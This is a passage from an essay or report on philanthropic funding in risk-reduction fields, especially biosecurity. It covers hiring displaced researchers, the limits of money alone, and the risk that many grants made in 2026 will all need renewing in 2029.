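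Money probably matters more in biosecurity. Experienced researchers have lost grants or jobs to federal cuts since 2025, so a donor could hire people who wouldn't need years of training. Those who need a laboratory would cost much more to support, however. The opportunity may be short, because these researchers are unlikely to wait for the next funding round before starting other careers.

More money alone would therefore speed growth in some places but not in the field as a whole, at least for the next year or two. Some of it would raise salaries or move people from one risk organisation to another. Donors could achieve more by addressing the other limits, for example by paying senior scientists in nearby subjects to change direction, hiring managers to free researchers' time, or giving good postdocs five-year contracts. These measures would take longer to increase the headcount than a round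 of new fellowships.

Rapid growth also means that many grants come up for renewal at once. If organisations hire hundreds of people on three-year grants in 2026, those grants will all run out in 2029. A donor whose budget hasn't grown since 2026 will then have to choose between renewing those grants and funding jobs for the students who started their doctorates during the boom.
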